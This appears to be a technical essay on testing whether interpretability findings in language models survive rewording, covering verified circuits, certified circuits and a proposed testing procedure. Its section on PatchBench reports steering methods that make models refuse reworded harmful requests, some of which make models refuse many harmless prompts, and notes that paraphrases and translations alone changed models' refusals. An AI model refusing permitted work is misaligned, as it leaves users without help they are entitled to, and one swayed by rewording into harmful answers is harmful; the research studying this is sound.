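Tests on samples always leave some inputs unchecked, so several teams have tried to prove that a circuit is reliable. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region. For an input **x**, they choose a radius ε and a tolerance δ and require that

‖circuit(**z**) − model(**z**)‖ ≤ δ for every **z** within ε of **x**

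The method joins a copy of the circuit to the full model so that both receive the same input. A program called a verifier then checks whether any input in the region could make their outputs differ by more than δ. The search removes a part from the circuit only if the verifier can prove that no such input exists without that part.

The tests used small image classifiers. Circuits from an ordinary search, which checks only sampled inputs, met the requirement in 9.5–46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The verified circuits always met it, by construction, and were only slightly larger. On handwritten digits, the verified search took about ten minutes, compared with a third of a second for the ordinary search.

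Replacing "store" with "shop" swaps one token's vector for another's, so the input can't change by a tiny amount the way an image's pixels can. If a proof covers a radius of 0.1 around the original vectors and the nearest other token is 0.8 away, the proof covers infinitely many vectors but only one real sentence, the original. A paraphrase that adds a word also adds a vector, so the proof doesn't cover it at any radius.

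*NLP Verification* (2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between regions of vector space and sentences with the same meaning. It draws the region around the vectors of several similar sentences. This could let a proof cover paraphrases, but a region large enough to hold them might also contain sentences that mean something else.

Another option is to list the inputs and prove that the finding holds for each one. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved that a three-edge circuit chooses the correct closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The proof also shows that listed prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways get the same answer, a property called invariance. Researchers could include paraphrases in such a list.

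But the circuit belongs to a model that Somani altered for the purpose. He removed the normalization layers from a model the size of GPT-2 small, replaced attention heads with small programs that a person can read, and retrained only the programs' outputs. Even then, the solver found a counterexample outside the list. For a nearly identical task with brackets, the extracted circuit was exact only when it included all 144 heads. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that provable methods are still limited to small models because verification is hard to scale.

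### A guarantee about the set of prompts

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee that applies to discrete changes and works with an ordinary GPT-2 small. It covers which edges the search would still include in the circuit if someone changed a few of the prompts.

One IOI experiment ran EAP-IG 1,000 times on random subsets of 100 prompts, independently deleting each prompt with 95% probability in each run. It kept only edges shown, with high confidence, to appear in more than 90% of such runs. If nine of the original prompts are replaced, a run leaves out all nine with probability 0.95⁹ = 0.63, so the replacements can affect at most 37% of runs. An edge that appeared in 90% of runs would therefore still appear in at least 53%. With ten replacements, this lower limit falls just below half, so an edge is guaranteed to appear in most runs only if at most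 nine prompts are replaced.

The argument shows only that the edge keeps its majority, which is weaker than the theorem's claim that it would pass the 90% test again. The larger guarantees are also harder to interpret because some tasks used a deletion rate of 99%. That rate leaves one prompt per rerun on average and none in 37% of reruns, so the result depends on how the method treats an empty set.

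The guarantee holds whether the nine replacements are paraphrases or anything else, because most reruns never include them. It therefore protects a circuit from a few odd examples, but not from a full rewording, which would replace all 100 prompts.

Anani and colleagues also tested their circuits on prompts with added distractions, such as a clause about one person repeatedly asking the other about a necklace. On the harder version of IOI, the certified circuit reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for an ordinary circuit and 79% for the full model. They picked the settings that did best on these prompts, which makes the result less impressive. A circuit that beats the model is also not reproducing its behaviour, as happened with the IOI circuit when both names were repeated. The certified circuit's clearer benefit is its size, since on the original IOI prompts it matched the ordinary one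 with 13% of the model's edges instead of 30%.

### Repairs tested on reworded prompts

When a finding is used to correct a model's behaviour, researchers can test directly whether the correction survives rewording. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 harmful requests that open models had answered when they should have refused. They call their repairs for these failures "activation patching", but these are forms of steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations to make it refuse.

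For each request, they had a language model write 19 variants with the same harmful intent: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. They also generated ten harmless prompts, half with the structure of the original request and half with its key words. The table gives average results over four models:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
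|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4 | 98.4 |
| CAST | 72.5 | 80.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8 | 89.7 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3 | 83.1 |
| AST | 90.2 | 51.5 |

The first row shows the effect of wording before any repair. The models refused about 30% of the prompts in these sets, although they had answered every original request.

The repairs carried over to many paraphrases. Canesse and colleagues don't report refusal rates for paraphrases separately, but paraphrases make up ten of the 20 harmful prompts in each set. With AlphaSteer, the models refused an average of 79.8% of the harmful prompts, so even if they refused all the others, they must have refused about 60% of the paraphrases. For AST, the minimum is about 80%.

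AlphaSteer and AdaSteer used 1,500 harmful prompts, including rewordings of other requests in the same benchmark, to find a direction for refusal. AST adds the same vector to every prompt, so it's no surprise that its effect survives paraphrase. It also made the models refuse almost half of the harmless prompts.

General ability tests can miss this damage. With CAST, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.07 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless prompts it answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. With AlphaSteer, the same model rarely refused harmless prompts because of their words but often refused them because of their structure. Steering that reacts to the form of a request is likely to be sensitive to rewording.

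The balance between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones can also change with the model. With AST, the much larger Llama-4-Scout refused only 62.5% of harmful prompts and answered 94.5% of harmless ones.

### A test for a new finding

The following procedure combines the useful parts of these studies. It is written for circuits, but most of it also works for features.

1. **Write the wordings before the search.** Prepare several templates that vary one thing at a time, such as the order of the names, the grammar or the vocabulary. Set aside some paraphrases, including at least one whole template, and don't use them to find the circuit, choose its size or label its parts.

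2. **Check that the model's answer is unchanged.** Run the full model on every wording. Analyse the prompts whose answer changes separately, and report how many there are. For the rest, record how strongly the model prefers the right answer, since faithfulness ratios become unreliable when that preference is weak.

3. **Search each template separately.** Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts per variant for the search and 200 others for testing. A pooled search could combine several mechanisms into one circuit. Use the same circuit size and the same method of ablation throughout.

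4. **Measure the effect of resampling.** Repeat the search on fresh samples from the same template and calculate the average overlap. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Judge the overlap between templates against this baseline instead of a fixed bar such as their tentative 0.8.

5. **Compare with chance.** Draw random sets of edges of the same size, and also find a circuit for a different task to reveal parts that the model uses for everything. For a feature, measure how often it fires on paraphrases of unrelated texts.

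6. **Test transfer in both directions.** Run template A's circuit on B and B's circuit on A, keeping only the selected edges intact. Rai and colleagues subtract the borrowed circuit's faithfulness from that of the template's own circuit, and count a failure only if the shortfall exceeds the variation from resampling the test prompts. If B's own circuit scores 0.85, A's scores 0.70 on B, and the normal variation is 0.05, the transfer has failed. For a feature, force its activation up or down on each wording and compare the effects.

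7. **Include prompts that should behave differently.** Keep the words or the structure but change the meaning, as in the harmless prompts of PatchBench. A finding that also "survives" this change is probably about the form of the prompt.

Researchers are most likely to simplify the sixth step, by testing transfer in only one direction or relying on overlap. Rai and colleagues tested 136 pairs of task variants, some of which differed in more than wording. Circuits transferred both ways in 43 pairs, one way in 86 and neither way in 7. The median edge overlap was almost the same for the two-way pairs (0.54) as for the one-way pairs (0.55).

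If a circuit transfers between wordings A and B in only one direction, the result needs a further check. A's circuit may contain everything B needs plus some extra parts, or the two may be different mechanisms that share some edges. Adding B's missing edges to A's circuit a few at a time would help distinguish these cases. If a few edges restore performance, the original search probably missed them. If restoring it takes most of B's circuit, the researcher should report two circuits and state which wordings each covers.
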